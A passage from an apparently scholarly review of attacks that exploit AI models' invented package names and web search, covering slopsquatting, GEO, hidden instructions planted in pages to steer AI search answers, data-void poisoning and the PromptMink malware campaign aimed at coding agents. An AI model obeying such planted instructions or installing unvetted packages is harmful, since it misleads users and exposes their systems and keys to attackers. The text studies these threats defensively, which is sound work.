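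Most of the nonexistent addresses are also useless to a squatter. About half are made-up pages on real sites, and another 39.5% are made-up subdomains of real domains, which outsiders usually can't claim. Only 10.8%, or roughly 87,000 addresses, are on a domain that nobody owns. Unit 42 also reports about 250,000 unregistered domains, which is hard to reconcile with that figure because 87,000 addresses can't contain 250,000 different domains.

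Unit 42 then watched for new registrations of the domains on its list. According to its summary, attackers registered some of them 18 to 51 days after a model first produced them. In the five such cases Unit 42 describes, the gap was 23 to 51 days. In the 51-day case, someone copied the look of a national postal service and offered visitors a malicious Android app. In the 23-day case, a phishing site imitated a postal service's online marketplace to steal card details.

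The attacks were real, but Unit 42 doesn't show that the attackers got the names from a model. Its researchers found an AI coding assistant's project folder on the fake marketplace's server, which indicates how the attacker wrote the software but not how they chose the domain. Several of the names join a brand to a word like "login" or "business", as phishers did long before language models. In a sixth case, the attacker had registered the domain 11 months before Unit 42's models generated it.

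Some phishing domains probably also match the list by chance, since it has 250,000 domains for 913 brands, or more than 270 per brand. To tell whether attackers use models to pick names, we would need to know how many phishing domains for the same brands were not on the list. None of the cases includes a victim whom a model had sent to the site. Brands can still use Unit 42's list to anticipate likely phishing domains, however attackers choose them.

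### One mistake in 237 repositories

The origin of the invented npm package that Eriksen claimed in January 2026 is much clearer. Its name, react-codeshift, combines the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen traced it to a single change to a public GitHub repository on 17 October 2025, which added 47 skills written by a language model. Nobody seems to have reviewed them, and at least two included instructions for agents to run the nonexistent package.

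About a hundred of the 237 repositories are forks, which are complete copies of the original repository. One user put the skill into more than 30 of their own repositories, and somebody translated it into Japanese. Eriksen found no major project among the 237.

Files in 237 repositories mention the package, and nearly all of those mentions are copies of one mistake. People sometimes misreport this as 237 repositories that downloaded it. Eriksen's empty package had about 74 downloads on its first day, which is normal for a new package because mirrors and security scanners fetch everything. Over the next five days it had 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3. Such packages usually get no downloads after the first day, so Eriksen attributes these twelve to agents following the skill files. That is a reasonable guess, though downloads by a person who ran the command by hand would look the same in the statistics.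 Nobody was harmed, and Eriksen still holds the name.

The numbers are small, but the case matters because a model had to make the mistake only once, as with the install command that Alibaba copied. Every agent that loads the file now gets the name, even if its own model would never have invented it.

Companies' own documentation can have the same effect. Many websites now offer a file called llms.txt to help AI systems read the site. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that researchers at an Israeli startup examined 8,265 such files on the sites of defence contractors, technology companies and other large firms, and found 120 that referred to packages or domains nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of these names and published packages that did nothing but contact their server when run.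 The first contact came within an hour.

TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that it came from a Fortune 500 company and that a few dozen more followed. 三村 (2026), in *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* ("Supply-chain risk in llms.txt files for AI agents"), gives somewhat different counts and adds that a real malicious npm package turned up in a case connected with the company Clerk.

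This is the best evidence so far that agents inside real companies install unknown packages because they read instructions to do so. It is weaker evidence about invented names, because TechRadar lists human error, renamed or abandoned packages, and copying mistakes among the possible causes, along with documentation that a model made up. Neither the agent nor an attacker needs to know which of these produced the name.

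### The botnet that nobody has built

Spira and colleagues expect attackers to use misnamed projects and skills to assemble botnets. They are extrapolating from experiments on their own machines. Their prediction depends on many people asking for new projects by title alone, which seems likely but which they didn't measure, and on hostile files staying online long enough to reach those people.

The harmless stand-ins could not test this last point, because they contained nothing for GitHub's and ClawHub's malware checks to find. ClawHub told the researchers that registering a name isn't enough for an attack, because it scans what people publish. Spira and colleagues answer that others have evaded such scanners with simple techniques, and they cite a count of 824 malicious skills on ClawHub.

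The danger can also change within months. With a January 2026 version of Cursor CLI, one Gemini model gave the wrong address for the earphone software in 65% to 75% of runs. By April, with a newer version of the CLI, the same model was wrong in about 6% of runs when asked directly to fetch the project, because it nearly always searched first. When asked only to write out the command, it was still wrong in 90% of runs.

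Unit 42 warns that an agent could fetch an invented address and leak secrets or obey instructions on the page before any person gets involved. It describes this as a scenario and reports no actual case.

Most of the companies that Spira and colleagues notified did not treat the problem as their responsibility. GitHub, where anyone can create a repository under an unclaimed name, saw no security risk in its service. Cursor, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI said their bug bounty programmes don't cover this kind of report. OpenClaw said its users are responsible for the skills they install. Google filed a bug report, Cline said it would consider warnings, and ClawHub was looking into reserving the names that agents are most likely to get wrong.

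## How do outsiders shape what a model reads when it searches?

In the tests on new GitHub projects, the assistants that usually searched the web first were wrong far less often. But searching also exposes a model to pages that outsiders have written for it to find. Website owners openly rewrite their pages so that AI search engines will cite or recommend them. They call this generative engine optimization (GEO), and agencies sell it as a service.

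### Four steps from question to answer

Once the model has written its search queries, a retriever collects pages that match and a reranker sorts them by relevance. The model then answers from the top few and cites them. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SAGEO Arena*, put everything after the query into one formula:

A = G(q, F(q, R_k(q, D))).

Here D is the collection of pages, R_k picks the k pages that best match the query q, F reorders them, and G writes the answer A. A page dropped at one step can't influence later steps. Each step is also biased in stable ways that an outsider can learn.

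At the query step, the outsider has to guess which words the model will search for. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, noticed that ChatGPT's interface revealed its internal queries in detail, and reported this to OpenAI. An outsider who can't see the queries can look for pages that come up however the query is worded. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes an attacker who runs many related searches, notes which forum threads keep appearing, and adds text to those threads. A typical target would be a popular thread about cancelling a subscription.

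Many retrievers use BM25, a formula that favours pages containing the query's words and adjusts for length. Anyone can therefore help a page rank higher by writing in the searcher's vocabulary, especially in titles and descriptions.

AI search engines also often cite the same sites. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues put the same 120 questions to ten AI search platforms in March 2026 and collected 17,211 citations. The 20 most-cited domains accounted for 20.5% of citations on DeepSeek and 70.8% on Baidu's Wenxin, the lowest and highest shares among the platforms. On average, about eight of each platform's ten most-cited domains let ordinary users publish. The researchers then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing sites, and on 15 of them a newcomer could do both with little or moderate effort.

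Citations reflect the whole process, so these figures don't show at which step the preference for certain sites arises. Outsiders often can't see which pages an engine retrieved and then dropped. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026), for example, withdrew a planned experiment because Perplexity's list of "search results" was identical to its list of citations in every response collected.

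The reranker in the experiments of Kim and colleagues preferred pages that answered the question near the top, and ranked pages lower if they went beyond the question. The model that writes the answer also has preferences. In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) gave several models eight product pages from each of 50 categories and asked for recommendations. They shuffled the pages and swapped product names between the texts to separate the effects of name, text and position. All the models tended to favour products whose pages came early in the input. GPT-4 Turbo's recommendations depended heavily on the product's name and very little on the page's text. Current models will have different preferences from these older ones, but an outsider can measure them in the same way.

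### Useful rewriting, unsupported claims and hidden instructions

Some generative engine optimization (GEO) makes accurate information easier to find and quote, while some adds persuasive but unsupported claims. A third practice is to put hidden text on the page with instructions meant only for the model.

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *GEO* and ran the first large test. They collected 10,000 queries, each with the top five Google results, and used 1,000 of them for testing. A language model rewrote one of the five pages in nine ways, and GPT-3.5 answered the query using all five. The score was the page's share of the words in the answer, with less weight for sentences further down. An unedited page scored 19.3. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2, a gain of about 40%, while adding statistics raised it to 25.2 and smoother prose to 24.7. Stuffing the page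 with search terms, an old tactic from ordinary search, lowered it to 17.7. On Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine, quotations raised the score from 24.1 to 29.1.

Quotations and statistics are useful if they are true, but the test didn't depend on whether they were. In one published example, the rewriting model added an unsourced claim of "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" to a page about robots and work, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. *AgenticGEO* (2026) instructs its rewriting model to strengthen the tone without adding facts or unverifiable claims. That rule is sensible for an honest publisher, but a search engine receives only the finished page and can't determine whether the publisher followed it.

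Most of the features that help a page get cited are also features of a good page. Guerra and colleagues tested 15 features and found five that helped: correct technical terms, a summary at the top, citations, statistics and safety advice. Anyone can add all five to a false story. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, discuss a shop that claims to "sell the best and cheapest smartphones" because people search for those words. Matching a page to likely searches is accepted practice, so a search engine would have to check whether the shop's claim is true before it could object to the page.

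Some outsiders hide instructions to the model in web pages. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, put a note on his website asking Bing to mention that he is a time travel expert. Microsoft's Copilot then did, according to *When LLMs Learn to Lie* in Communications of the ACM. Nestaas and colleagues made web pages for fake cameras and hid an instruction in tiny white type on some of the pages. Bing Copilot recommended the fake cameras in 34.0% of its answers without the instruction and 59.4% with it, slightly more often than real cameras from established brands (57.9%).

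The instruction can also sit on someone else's page. In another test, one page carried an instruction for Bing to cite a single fictitious newspaper and ignore its competitors. This worked in at most 25% of trials, and most often when the page came last in the model's input, whereas ordinary product pages did better near the beginning. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models repeated attacks of this kind between publishers. Hu argues that this influence on neighbouring pages is a basic difference from ordinary search, where a manipulated page mainly changes its own rank.

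A filter that removed every hidden instruction would still leave unsupported claims, which can also influence a model. Nestaas and colleagues edited the descriptions a model uses to choose its plugins (external tools). Mild praise had no effect, but wildly exaggerated claims changed the model's choices, even without any instructions.

Both 2024 studies of manipulation mostly bypassed the search step. Nestaas and colleagues usually told Bing which domain to look at, and Pfrommer and colleagues gave Perplexity's model the addresses of their pages. In one exception, Nestaas's group added a footnote to their laboratory's GitHub page, which already ranked highly, saying that the page was the only reliable source about their work. Copilot and Perplexity found the page through a normal search, and several of the models repeated the claim.

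### Does a rewritten page still get found?

Aggarwal and colleagues gave the model the same five sources before and after the rewrite, so a page couldn't drop out of the set. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that most later research on GEO has kept this setup.

Kim and colleagues tested the missing steps on 171,003 web pages and 2,700 queries from nine fields. They ran each query with BM25 as the retriever and GPT-5-mini as the answering model, then picked one of the ten pages that had reached the model. A language model rewrote that page without seeing the query. The researchers put the new version back into the collection and ran the query again. They tried ten rewriting strategies, and the rows marked "average" cover all ten:

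| What the rewrite changed | Page in retriever's top 20 | Page in reranker's top 10 | Page cited in answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | 100% | 50% |
| Body text (average) | 53% | 84% | 47% |
| Body text (AutoGEO) | 37% | 58% | 39% |
| Title, description, headings and markup (average) | 71% | 83% | 52% |
| Both (average) | 67% | 75% | 48% |
| Both, tailored to each step | 75% | 80% | 58% |

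Rewriting the body text, which is what most GEO methods do, made the average page slightly less likely to be cited. Adding technical or unusual words was especially harmful at retrieval. One rewrite replaced "sleeping" with "somnolence", which few people type into a search box.

AutoGEO, which learns what AI search engines tend to cite and rewrites pages accordingly, did worst. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), which introduced it, reports that it consistently beats other GEO methods without making the engines' answers less useful. Both results can be right, since AutoGEO's own tests held the set of pages fixed. Its rewrites were long and used fewer of the query's words, which does no harm once the model has the page.

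How much a rewrite hurts a page's chance of being retrieved depends on the retriever. AutoGEO's rewritten pages were 36% less likely to make the top 20 under BM25, which matches words, but only 2% less likely under a retriever that compares meanings. An outsider who doesn't know which kind a commercial engine uses can't predict how large the drop will be.

Kim and colleagues also call reranking a persistent bottleneck, because every strategy lost pages at that stage. Part of that loss comes from the test's design, since every page started in the top ten and reshuffling could only push pages out. Even the mildest rewrites lost 9%, and comparing them with a neutral rewrite would show how much of the loss is noise.

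The last row of the table is more useful to an outsider. It describes a rewrite that puts names and figures in the title and description for the retriever, and opens the text with the main claim for the model. Citations rose from 50% to 58%, a modest gain for a page already competing with good alternatives.

### Planted pages on working systems

Liu and colleagues tested the whole route on the ten commercial platforms. In April 2026 they published 27 articles on nine sites that the platforms often cite. The articles covered an invented concept, an invented product, and an opinion on a widely discussed subject. Each contained distinctive phrases or numbers so the researchers could recognise their material in an answer.

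Over seven days, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated a planted phrase or number. Eight of the ten platforms cited the invented concept. The topics differed a great deal, as the rates from the day a platform first cited an article show:

| Topic | Answers citing a planted article | Answers repeating planted content |
|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 62.9% | 32.2% |
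| Invented product | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on a familiar subject | 18.8% | 3.5% |

These rates exclude platforms that never cited the articles, so they describe the method only where it had some success. A model can also cite an article without adopting its content. Perplexity cited the invented concept in 37.1% of its answers but repeated the planted details in none, while ByteDance's Doubao repeated them in 65.7%.

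The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. In a separate comparison, one article on a site that the platforms favour had more effect than 20 matching posts on a site they don't. None of the 40 posts on a self-hosted blog was cited within a week.

Companies already sell generative engine optimization (GEO), a service that tries to get a client's content into AI search answers. Liu and colleagues paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote a research topic they had made up. The vendor placed 13 posts on five sites, and within an hour one AI search platform cited a post and repeated its planted details. This single purchase shows that the service can work, but not how often.

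In June 2026, Reddit users invented a story that Vice President Vance had bitten President Trump and infected him with rabies. *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* ("Vance bit Trump and infected him with rabies"; Antipov, 2026) describes it as an experiment that used fake posts, screenshots and a sham website. AI search tools presented the story as true, and DuckDuckGo's gave users the false answer that Trump had died of rabies (Tom's Guide, *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*).

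Deployed assistants don't always repeat the false claims they find, however. In August 2026 the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested them with false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than ordinary search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. One likely reason for the difference from the rabies story is that well-known propaganda has attracted rebuttals that a model can find, while probably nobody had published a rebuttal of the rabies story.

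### Why little-covered topics are easiest to capture

Researchers use the term "data void" for a topic on which little or no reliable information exists. An outsider who writes about such a topic has few competitors for a place among the handful of search results the model reads.

*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) uses a simulated web in which each product category has 18 honest pages, or six in a sparse version. The attacker adds three pages to a category, and the search engine returns four pages per query. If the engine picked four of the category's pages at random, at least one hostile page would appear in 1 − C(18,4)/C(21,4), or about 49%, of searches in the normal version, and in 1 − C(6,4)/C(9,4), or about 88%, in the sparse one. Real engines don't choose at random, and an attacker who writes pages to suit the search engine should do better.

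The model is also less able to check what a page says about a new term. On a familiar subject, it can compare the page with other pages and with what it learned in training, but a term that someone coined last week won't appear in either. If the attacker coined the term, the attacker's page will exactly match a search for it.

Guerra and colleagues built 56 data voids and published a single page for each. They followed five strategies that propagandists have used on ordinary search engines:

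- writing about breaking news before reliable reports appear
- coining a new term
- taking over an old term that others have stopped writing about
- splitting a subject so that different wordings lead to different pages
- answering loaded questions that reputable sites ignore

They then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always with a citation. The figure was 42.3% for sites that search engines had already indexed, so it was much lower for pages that search engines still had to discover. The models attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted content they cited or used. A sceptical tone helped a little at most.

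These rates apply only when the user asks about the planted term. In Guerra and colleagues' example, someone recommends an invented supplement in a forum for parents and urges the others to look it up. A parent who asks whether that supplement is safe may get an answer built on the seller's own pages, but one who asks which supplements are safe for children probably won't, because many other pages address that question. Competition from other pages may also explain why the invented product in the Chinese study did so much worse than the invented concept. Nobody else had written about either, but searches about what to buy also return pages about rival products.

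Users of an ordinary search page can see when the results are few and odd, but an AI's answer looks much the same whether it draws on twenty good sources or one planted page.

### Packages written for coding assistants

Coding assistants also choose among software packages that other people have described. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026), a report for the security company ReversingLabs, describes a campaign called PromptMink that seems to have exploited this. Over seven months from September 2025, the attackers published 60 packages in more than 300 versions, almost all on npm.

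The attackers used two layers of packages. The bait packages offered working functions for cryptocurrency projects and contained no malicious code. Each required many other packages, most of them popular and harmless, but one was a payload package that stole passwords and keys. When npm removed one payload on 7 October 2025, the attackers uploaded the same code under a new name that day and then pointed a bait package to it. The bait package stayed online and kept its reputation.

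In each package's documentation, the attackers boasted about how well it did its job. Pezo takes these boasts, together with the number of packages, as a sign that the attackers were writing for AI agents looking for a package to fit a task. Two cases support this. In January 2026, a bot on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, wrote that one of the bait packages had a function the bot needed to create a cryptocurrency. On 28 February, a change co-authored by Claude Opus added the same package to an automated trading program, which exposed its users' wallets to the attackers.

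The evidence that agents were the main target is suggestive at best. Pezo writes that the packages fooled coding agents more often than people, but gives no counts. The record of the February change shows that Claude helped write it, but not whether Claude or the human developer picked the package. The attribution to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea, rests on the servers, the choice of targets and the attackers' persistence.

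Slopsquatting depends on a model repeating its own mistake, whereas the PromptMink attackers chose their own package names and tried to make models recommend them. In terms of the squatter's sum, they worked to raise p(n), the share of answers that contain the name, which took months of maintenance. Pezo points out that an attacker can also test a lure before using it, which is much easier with a coding assistant that anyone can query than with a human developer.

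This can work even if the model makes no factual error. The package exists, its functions do what the documentation promises, and a check that only looks up the name in the registry will pass it. An attacker can steer the choice more directly by putting the recommendation in a skill file that the agent loads as trusted guidance. *Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in experiments with several open models.

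## What does strategic classification explain, and where does it stop fitting?

Someone who rewrites a page to suit an AI search engine is much like a spammer who rewords an e-mail to get past a filter. Strategic classification studies decision rules whose subjects change their features to get a better decision, and it grew partly out of work on spam. It explains why a predictable rule encourages this behaviour and who is worse off when the rule's owner tries to prevent it. The theory fits competition between web pages fairly well but fits slopsquatting badly, mainly because the model never evaluates the squatter.

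### From spam filters to school admissions

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Each feature of an e-mail that the adversary changes has a cost, and the adversary makes the changes only if getting past the filter is worth more than their total cost. A spammer therefore won't reword a message so heavily that it no longer sells anything. The filter's designer works out which changes would be worthwhile for the adversary and builds the filter to account for them. The paper also lists the manipulation of web search rankings as another case.

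In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) made the designer of a spam filter the leader, who commits to a model that the spammer can then study. They found it unrealistic to assume, as earlier work often had, that the spammer wants to do as much damage as possible or that both sides choose at the same moment. A fraudster wants profit, which isn't the exact opposite of what an e-mail provider wants. And the equilibrium of a simultaneous game guarantees the provider nothing if the spammer can probe the filter first.

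*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) extended the idea to people who may well deserve a good decision. In its example, a school learns that children from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school admits children on that basis, parents can fill an attic with unread books. The paper's game is the earlier one between the bank and the loan applicant, with the bank renamed the Jury and the applicant the Contestant. The Jury's rule f assigns every possible set of features either +1 (accepted) or −1 (rejected). The Contestant, whose true features are x, changes them to the z that maximises f(z) − c(x, z), where c is the cost of the change. The decision is correct if f(z) matches h(x), the right decision for the original features.

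The Jury wants the rule that makes the fewest errors after the contestants have moved. Acceptance raises f from −1 to +1, so a rejected contestant moves whenever reaching an accepted position costs less than 2.

In the simplest case, each position x has a number g(x), and the cost of moving from x to z is c(x, z) = max(0, g(z) − g(x)). For the books, g is the price of the collection. A contestant who moves will pick the accepted position with the lowest g, so a threshold on g works as well for the Jury as any other rule. To choose the threshold, the Jury can take a sample of people whose correct decisions it knows, count the errors each threshold would leave after everyone moved, and keep the one with the fewest. Hardt and colleagues proved that this method comes close to the best achievable accuracy.

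For general cost functions, even a close approximation to the best rule is NP-hard to find, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as a special case of performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment changes the data they later receive. It proves that no efficient method can find even a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve, unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal.

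These are worst-case results, and a designer who knows roughly how much people lose by manipulating their inputs may still do well. Hardt and colleagues tried their method on spam reviews from the Brazilian social network Apontador. Their cost function reflected what a spammer loses by changing a message. A spammer who removes a link to malware, for example, loses a lot because the message no longer serves its purpose. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost function was only approximately right.

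### A bar at 60 and a bar at 70

Suppose a school wants to admit everyone with a true score of at least 60 out of 100. Applicants can raise their reported scores without learning anything useful, say by practising test tricks, and they will do this for up to 10 points if it gets them in. If the school publishes a bar of 60, applicants with true scores between 50 and 60 raise their scores to 60 and get in. If it publishes a bar of 70, those applicants would need more than 10 points, so they don't try. Applicants between 60 and 70 need at most 10 points, so they raise their scores and get in. The school now admits exactly the qualified applicants, but those with true scores below 70 have to do useless work to be admitted.

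Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost to the honest the social burden. They define it as the least effort that would get a qualified person accepted, averaged over all qualified people. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, prefer to count only the effort that qualified people actually make, which they call the cost of strategy. If true scores range evenly from 0 to 100, the example works out as follows, with both costs in points per qualified applicant:

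| Published bar | Wrong decisions (share of all applicants) | Social burden | Cost of strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 5% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 70 | 0% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 75 | 5% | 2.81 | 1.25 |

The two measures differ at a bar of 75 because qualified applicants with true scores below 65 give up. They make no effort, but the social burden still includes the effort they would have needed to be admitted.

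Milli and colleagues proved that the trade-off between bars of 60 and 70 holds for a broad class of cost functions. Any rule more accurate than the one the institution would use if nobody gamed it also has a higher social burden. They argue that institutions should often choose an intermediate rule. In the example, a bar of 65 removes half the errors for a quarter of the burden.

The burden can also fall unevenly. Suppose that members of one group need twice as much effort to gain each point, so they will raise their scores by at most 5 points to get in. With a bar of 70, members of this group with true scores between 60 and 65 stay out, although equally qualified people from other groups get in. Milli and colleagues found that the gap in burden between advantaged and disadvantaged groups widens as the institution becomes more accurate. Braverman and Garg point out that a group can benefit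 from finding it harder to raise scores if the institution may use a separate rule for that group. In this example, a bar of 65 for the group would admit all its qualified members and nobody else.

### When a higher bar stops working

The higher bar works because qualified applicants start closer to it. An applicant with a true score of 62 needs 8 more points to reach 70, while one with a true score of 55 needs 15. Milli and colleagues assume that the more likely someone is to be qualified, the easier it is for that person to reach any given higher position.

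Suppose instead that a forger sells any score for the same fee. If the fee is less than admission is worth, everyone below the bar buys a score, and raising the bar just means more people buy one. If the fee is more than admission is worth, nobody buys, and the school can leave the bar at 60. Raising the bar helps only if faking costs the unqualified more than it costs the qualified.

Braverman and Garg describe two situations in which raising the bar fails. In the first, people can move between certain positions without effort, so no fixed rule can separate those who start there. In the second, the highest possible score is too low. If it were 65, the school could not set a bar of 70, and any bar it could set would either let in some unqualified applicants or turn everyone away. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) shows that an institution can do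 better in such cases by drawing its rule at random.

### Gaming and real improvement

So far, effort has changed only the reported score. Podimata separates causal features, which affect whether someone is qualified, from proxy features, which don't. For example, opening another credit card changes a proxy for creditworthiness, while studying more changes a cause of success at school.

The school's best bar depends on this difference. If applicants reached the bar by studying, a bar of 60 would produce no errors, since everyone who started at 50 or above would be qualified by the time of the decision. Raising the bar to 70 would do harm, because applicants who started between 50 and 60 would no longer find it worthwhile to study and would remain unqualified.

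The same feature can invite gaming in one setting and improvement in another. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) add audits to the model and give the example of an applicant who can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, inflate their reported income for 0.3, or misreport their assets for 0.2. An applicant who gets caught ends up 2 units worse off than one who succeeds. If the firm detects 5% of fakes, the expected loss adds 0.1 to the cost of each kind of faking, and misreporting assets is still the lowest-cost option at 0.3. If it detects 40%, with the same scoring rule and base costs, inflating income costs 1.1 and misreporting assets costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

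### Pages that compete for a citation

A web page can take the contestant's place without much trouble. The page as its owner would have written it for readers alone is x, the rewritten page is z, and a citation is acceptance. The search engine wants to cite the pages that are most useful to its users. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, place generative engine optimization (GEO) in this tradition themselves. Their model gives each page a score:

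score = β · quality − α · manipulation + noise.

Here *manipulation* means surface features meant to attract citations, β is the weight on quality, and α is the strength of the engine's penalty. The higher a page scores relative to its competitors, the more likely the engine is to cite it. The publisher wants citations but has to pay for rewriting.

If good pages also tend to have the features that manipulators add, the engine's penalty for those features also falls on good pages. Xu and colleagues show, for a simplified version of the game, that the engine's best penalty gets weaker as the correlation between quality and manipulation grows, and falls to zero above a certain point. An honest publisher who adds true statistics and a clear summary may lose citations because spammers add the same things. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) notes that strategic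 edits were already hard to tell from ordinary ones when people wrote everything themselves. Publishers now use language models for ordinary writing too, which makes the two even harder to tell apart.

Goodhart's law, which Hardt and colleagues take as their starting point, implies that a feature becomes a worse sign of quality once people adapt to it. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated this for search. One language model ranked pages for 20 queries in each of six domains. The researchers identified the five features that best distinguished the top pages, and a second model rewrote about 29% of the other pages to match them. They repeated this for 20 rounds without changing the ranking model. A third model rated the pages' quality. The correlation between a page's quality and how closely it matched the top pages' features fell in all six domains, by 0.068 on average.

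In three domains, a comparison run rewrote pages towards random features instead. The correlation hardly changed in two of them and fell by 0.036 in the third, compared with 0.104 for that domain in the main experiment. The decline therefore seems to come mostly from rewriting pages to rank higher, but the effect is small, and the pages didn't steadily get worse. The simulated publishers also never consider whether a rewrite is worthwhile, because the program chooses at random which pages to rewrite. The experiment therefore shows what adaptation can do to a ranking rule, but not how much publishers would choose to adapt.

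Strategic classification fits less well when publishers compete to be cited in AI answers. An applicant to the imaginary school passes or fails regardless of how many others apply, but an AI answer cites only a few pages, so the bar for each publisher rises whenever a competitor improves.

A rewarded feature may also be harder for honest people to produce than for dishonest ones. An honest publisher who wants a striking statistic has to find one or do the research, while a dishonest one can make it up. Rewarding statistics more strongly might therefore burden honest publishers more, the reverse of what makes the bar of 70 work. This is an inference from the model, and nobody seems to have measured the two burdens. An engine could correct the imbalance by checking whether the statistics are true, which would make faking harder, as the firm's audits do.

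It's also less clear who moves first. In Xu and colleagues' game, the publisher leads each round by rewriting pages in response to the engine's previous defence, and the engine then adjusts. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) shows that the order depends on how often each side updates, and that the slower side effectively leads. A search engine that adjusts its ranking every day may therefore follow publishers who rewrite their pages twice a year, while a model that doesn't change until its next release leads squatters who can register a name in minutes.

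### Names that nobody has registered

None of these papers applies its model to slopsquatting, so the comparison is an interpretation. The main difference is that the language model doesn't classify the squatter. Its input is the developer's question, which the squatter doesn't change, so the model gives the same wrong name before and after somebody registers it. In the terms of Hardt and colleagues, the Jury's accuracy stays the same while the damage from its errors grows. A provider that tracks only how often its model invents names would not notice an attack.

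Squatters also differ from the school's applicants, some of whom deserve admission and so give the school a reason to keep the bar low. No squatter deserves the installations that a model mistakenly directs to a nonexistent package, so a provider can reduce invented names without harming anyone who deserves to benefit from them. The spam game of Dalvi and colleagues is a closer match, since only malicious e-mails change in it. But the spam filter examines the e-mail that the spammer changed, whereas the model invents a package name without examining what the squatter registers.

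Applicants in the standard model choose from positions that the Jury knows, at costs it also knows. A squatter can choose any name a model might invent, in a package registry, on GitHub, in a marketplace for skills or among web addresses. The squatter's best response is to register the most frequent names first and stop when the next one isn't worth its cost. In one setup from *Skills That Don't Exist*, the 25 most frequent invented names accounted for 63% of all invented recommendations and the top 50 for 96%. Each of the first 25 names would catch 2.5% of those recommendations on average and each of the next 25 about 1.3%, leaving 4% for all the rest. If names were expensive, a squatter would register a few dozen at most. But registering a package name is free, as Churilov points out, so a squatter has little reason to stop.

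Squatters also compete in a way that applicants don't. The school can admit everyone who meets its standard, but a package name has only one owner. Once an attacker registers the name, other attackers can't, and a defender can block them all by registering it first.

Strategic classification becomes relevant again when a developer's tool checks a package before installing it, because the tool is then judging what the squatter uploaded. The simplest check accepts any name that exists in the registry. Passing it takes the squatter no extra work, since the attack already requires registering the name.

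A stricter tool could check a package's age, download count or links to a known project. This would also hold back honest newcomers, because a legitimate new package has no history either. If the tool accepts only packages that are at least six months old, for example, honest developers and squatters both have to wait, so the rule separates them only if waiting hurts squatters more. It probably does if a squatter wants to exploit a project that is popular this week. The rule would do little against attackers like those in the PromptMink campaign, who maintained their packages for months.

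### What a model of squatting would need

Commitment, observation, best response and cost all carry over from strategic classification to slopsquatting. Keeping the model's workings secret offers little protection because, as Hardt and colleagues note, people can learn a rule from its decisions.

The description of the harm has to change, however, because a squatter changes what the output refers to and not the input. One way to write this, using the symbols of the squatter's sum, is

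expected harm = N · Σ p(n) · q · ℓ(s(n)), summed over all names n.

As before, N is the number of questions and p(n) is the share of answers that contain the name n, but q now covers every attempt to install n, successful or not. The new term s(n) is whatever currently exists under that name, and ℓ is the loss from trying to install it, which is close to zero if nothing is there. The squatter changes s(n), but a provider that trains and tests its model on a fixed world sees only p(n).

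The formula also involves more than two players. The provider influences p(n), the registry controls who can change s(n), and developers and the makers of their tools determine q. The developer bears most of the loss. In the standard model, the Jury both chooses the rule and suffers from its errors, so it has a reason to anticipate gaming. A provider or registry that doesn't bear the loss has less reason to do so. This may be part of why most of the companies that learned of the misnamed GitHub projects and skills treated them as someone else's responsibility.

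A model of squatting would also need detection and punishment, which Ebrahimi and Franceschetti include in their model of the firm and its applicants. There, faking stops being worthwhile once the probability of detection, multiplied by what a caught applicant loses, is at least as large as the net gain from faking. The same condition can be applied to a squatter whose attack would bring in $1,000 and costs $1 to set up. A squatter with a disposable account who is caught before the attack brings in money loses only the $1,000, so the attack remains worthwhile unless the chance of being caught that early is at least 99.9%. If getting caught also meant a fine of $9,000, a detection rate of about 10% would be enough to deter the attack, but a registry that knows only an uploader's e-mail address could hardly collect the fine.

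## When does retraining settle, and when does it chase the attackers?

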